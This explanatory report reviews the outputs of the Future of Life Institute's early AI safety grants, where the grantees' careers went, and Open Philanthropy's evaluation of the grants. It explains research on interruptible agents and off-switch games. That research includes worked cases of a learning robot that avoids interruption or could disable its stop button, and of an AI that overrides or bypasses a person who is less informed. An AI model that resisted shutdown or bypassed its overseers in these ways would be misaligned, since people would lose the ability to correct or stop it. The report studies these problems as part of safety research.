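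| Type of publication | Titles |
|---|---|
| Journal articles and papers for conferences or symposia | 29 |
| Workshop papers | 7 |
| Reports, preprints and manuscripts with no other outlet listed | 6 |

This was partly due to timing. For example, a journal had already accepted Nick Bostrom's report on openness, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*.

Eighteen of the 37 grants account for 41 of the 42 titles, and the remaining title is listed without a grant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) $250,000 grant has the most titles, with six. Of the 19 grants with no publications, four were for meetings or education. The rest had been running for at most sixteen months, so a lack of publications doesn't mean that a project had failed.

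FLI also counted 87 workshops that its grantees had "organized and/or participated in", but elsewhere in the same report it said they had participated in "over 60 workshops and conferences". The 15 funded workshops are a better measure of what the money added, because professors go to conferences anyway.

Some of the papers would probably have existed without FLI. Owain Evans had already written his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, on the subject of his later grant. His best-known paper from that grant appeared in December 2015, about three months after the first payments were due. The US Navy and the Pentagon's research agency had also supported it. The list includes two papers on data privacy from David Parkes's grant on economic rules between AIs, which look more like ordinary computer science than new work on AI safety.

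The list also omits "The Off-Switch Game", one of the most influential early papers from Berkeley, whose acknowledgements name FLI among its funders. The total only roughly counts what FLI's grantees wrote, so it is a poor measure of how much research resulted from FLI's funding.

### How to interrupt a learning system

A system that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid being stopped, even if nobody gave it a goal of staying on. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong, illustrates this with a warehouse robot. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns an average of only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

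Not counting the walk to the door, a trip outside now earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting earns. The robot learns to stay indoors because it treats the interruptions as part of the task. If it could disable its stop button, it might learn to do that instead.

In their remedy, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, as if it had chosen to stop. They then use a learning rule that ignores the interruption when estimating how good a situation is.

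Two standard algorithms show the difference. Each keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-run reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, it moves the estimate towards a target, where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation and γ is a discount on later rewards:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ × *Q* for the best action in *s*′
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × *Q* for the action actually taken in *s*′

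With almost no discount, the warehouse robot would learn the following:

| Algorithm | Value of going outside | Value of sorting | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1, as if it always carried the box | 0.6 | Go outside |
| Sarsa | 0.5, the average of carrying and stopping | 0.6 | Stay indoors |

Interruptions don't lower Q-learning's estimate, so disabling the button wouldn't raise it, and the robot has no incentive to resist. Sarsa needs a small change so that it updates its estimate with the action the robot would have chosen if nobody had stopped it.

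The proof covers only what happens in the long run. The robot must keep exploring to learn the task, so the button cannot always work at first. In one of the paper's schemes, a press fails with probability *c*/√*n* after *n* visits to a situation. If *c* = 1, one press in ten fails after 100 visits, and one in a hundred after 10,000. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. This trade-off is a problem for a machine that could do serious damage while it learns.

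The method also assumes that the designers gave the robot the right rewards. Because the robot acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, it doesn't prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong thought a robot due to shut down every night at 2 a.m. might need a completely different solution.

FLI lists the paper under Bostrom's $1.5 million grant, although its acknowledgements thank Alexander Tamas, who funded Armstrong's post, and do not mention FLI.

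### Learning from people who give in to temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman carried out Evans's plan to estimate people's biases and preferences together. In their main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, but it takes her past a doughnut shop, and she eats there instead.

An algorithm that looked only at where Alice ended up would infer that she prefers doughnuts. But the doughnut chain had a shop closer to where she started, and someone who simply wanted a doughnut would have gone there. Suppose such a person would take Alice's route by mistake 2% of the time, while someone who preferred the café but was easily tempted would take it 40% of the time. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that Alice was tempted is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.02), or about 95%.

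The researchers' program models many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs and impatience, and in whether they foresee giving in to temptation. It calculates how likely each would be to behave as observed. In one test, a person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program still gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, while a version that did not account for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

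False beliefs make the problem harder. Beth has the same tastes as Alice but takes a longer route to the café, perhaps to avoid the doughnuts. But if a noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have gone that way for noodles without knowing it was closed. One walk isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, so the program reports several, with a probability for each.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of the two walks. They rated temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, which matched the program's inferences. This is good evidence that the program's assumptions are reasonable, but people can misjudge one another, so their agreement doesn't prove that an inference is correct. The researchers also had to decide in advance which biases the program would consider.

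### Why a robot might accept being switched off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for a reason a robot might welcome interruption, instead of removing a reason to resist it as Orseau and Armstrong did. The robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

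Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) | 2 |
| Switch itself off | – | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

The robot keeps the possible gain and avoids the possible loss by deferring, so it has an incentive worth 4 to leave the off switch alone. In earlier work on the problem, MIRI had at best made an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

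The result assumes that the person is rational, meaning that she knows what the action is worth to her and switches the robot off exactly when the value is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that this is often unrealistic. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

Suppose she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

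| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to this person | Robot's choice with this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5 | Defer |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 7 | Defer |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | Act |

In this simple version, the robot defers only if the person makes mistakes less often than the robot's proposals are bad. A confident robot will therefore override a fallible person, which is sensible if its confidence is justified but dangerous if it is not.

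Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from. In the model, the robot's only source of information is the person's decision. If it had other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

### What happens when people know less than the machine

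Later researchers relaxed these assumptions one at a time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a local MIRI workshop, covers any pattern of human error and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the original result holds only if human feedback is free. In the example above, the robot would stop deferring to a perfect judge if asking her cost more than 4.

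*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) found a more serious problem. It kept the person perfectly rational but gave her and the AI different information. In its example, she wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows which kind of code it would run. All four combinations of version and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

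| | Old-style code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs old-style code without asking and consults her only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best joint plan is for the AI to bypass her half the time, although she reasons perfectly and they both want the same thing.

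The AI can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. But Garber and colleagues proved that giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, sometimes makes the AI defer less. This matters because people worry most about being able to switch off systems that know much more than they do.

### Are these lines of research still in use?

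Of the early work, Berkeley's has most clearly led to later research. Researchers now use the name "assistance games" for models like Russell's cooperative game between a person and a robot. Earlier experiments mostly involved tiny worlds where the person had about ten or fewer possible goals, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) deals with about 10⁴⁰⁰. Ten years after the Berkeley group's first paper, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes designing algorithms that provably play such games optimally as an open problem. It proposes methods for a narrower class of games in which the players communicate.

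The debate about off switches continues. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is unsure what they want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions the assumption that an agent would be indifferent to whether it had tried to evade an order, which is probably false for an agent that cares about people's wishes.

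*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Berkeley, follows up on Evans's problem by studying people who are still discovering what they like, such as someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If an observer knows only that her choices will, on average, become almost as good as the best available, the observer can learn which option is best for her, but cannot reliably learn how much she values the others. With a stronger assumption about how she chooses, the observer can learn more.

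Recent work on Orseau and Armstrong's method seems less common. Researchers extended it to several agents learning together and adopted interruption as a standard test problem. But companies mostly train language models with policy-search methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safe to interrupt.

Most of the recent papers are theoretical, so they are better evidence of academic interest than of commercial use. In everyday use, the closest method to learning goals from behaviour is training on human preferences, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the two similar in spirit.

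### Where the people went

Two winners of small grants helped to develop that method. Paul Christiano, by then at OpenAI, was first author of a 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons. Long Ouyang was first author of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. Their 2015 grants totalled $149,750, about 2% of the money FLI awarded. FLI can claim little credit for the later work, which OpenAI paid for, but FLI identified both researchers early.

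| Person | Position or project in 2015–16 | Later career |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Professor at Berkeley | Stayed at Berkeley |
| Percy Liang | Professor at Stanford | Stayed at Stanford |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Student at Stanford | Professor at Berkeley |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Student at Berkeley | Professor at MIT |
| Paul Christiano | Student at Berkeley | OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center |
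| Long Ouyang | Independent project on programming tools | OpenAI |
| Ramana Kumar | Project at Cambridge on self-reference | DeepMind |
| Miles Brundage | Policy fellow at Oxford | OpenAI |
| Owain Evans | Researcher at Oxford | Founded Truthful AI, a research nonprofit |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | Researcher at Stanford | Founded Ought, a research nonprofit, and co-founded Elicit, which makes AI research tools |
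| Francesca Rossi | Professor at Padova | IBM, working on AI ethics |
| Manuela Veloso | Professor at Carnegie Mellon | Head of AI research at JPMorgan Chase |

Younger researchers, most of whom had no permanent job to give up, moved more often than professors. Companies also hired people from the centres, including Jan Leike of Oxford. Anca Dragan of Berkeley later took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

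It is harder to say who stopped working on safety, partly because many grantees had never worked on it full-time. Veloso left the field when she moved to a bank, although her interest in explaining AI decisions is relevant to finance too. Stefano Ermon, whose grant was for reliable calculations with probabilities, became best known for research on systems that generate images, but he also helped develop a widely used method for training language models on human preferences, which many people would count as safety research. The table probably overstates how many people stayed in the field, since those who left research altogether are harder to trace.

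### How Open Philanthropy judged the grants

The most detailed public evaluation is still Open Philanthropy's, from April 2017. Its staff thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. They thought nine others were unlikely to have happened without the competition and promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself.

The staff were less enthusiastic about six projects on policy and strategy. At least some of these would probably have gone ahead anyway, and Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded them directly. The staff approved of two training grants. Even counting the eight grants to people in effective altruism, the comments cover at most 29 projects, so at least eight others received no particular comment.

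Open Philanthropy also looked at the roughly eight projects that had been below the funding line until it contributed. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. These results are encouraging for projects that nearly missed out, but grantees have a reason to describe their progress favourably.

The staff had little confidence in their judgements, because they had not examined the projects in depth. The evaluation was also not independent of FLI. Daniel Dewey, whose opinions feature prominently in it, had helped FLI run the competition, and FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication.

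FLI's efforts may have influenced government funding. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell argued for wording similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Federal agencies have far more money than FLI, so even a small change in what they ask for could matter more than many of the grants. But the letter seems to have prompted this contact, and Open Philanthropy did not know whether the competition played any part. It also suspected a link with a Pentagon programme on explainable AI but had no specific evidence.

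Among the centres, the Future of Humanity Institute makes the broadest claim. Its closing statement says that leading AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and specialised academic centres now pursue topics that once struggled to survive in a single philosophy department. This is true, and some of the institute's former staff work at these organisations. However, rapid progress in AI would have forced companies and governments to consider many of the same questions even if the institute had never existed.
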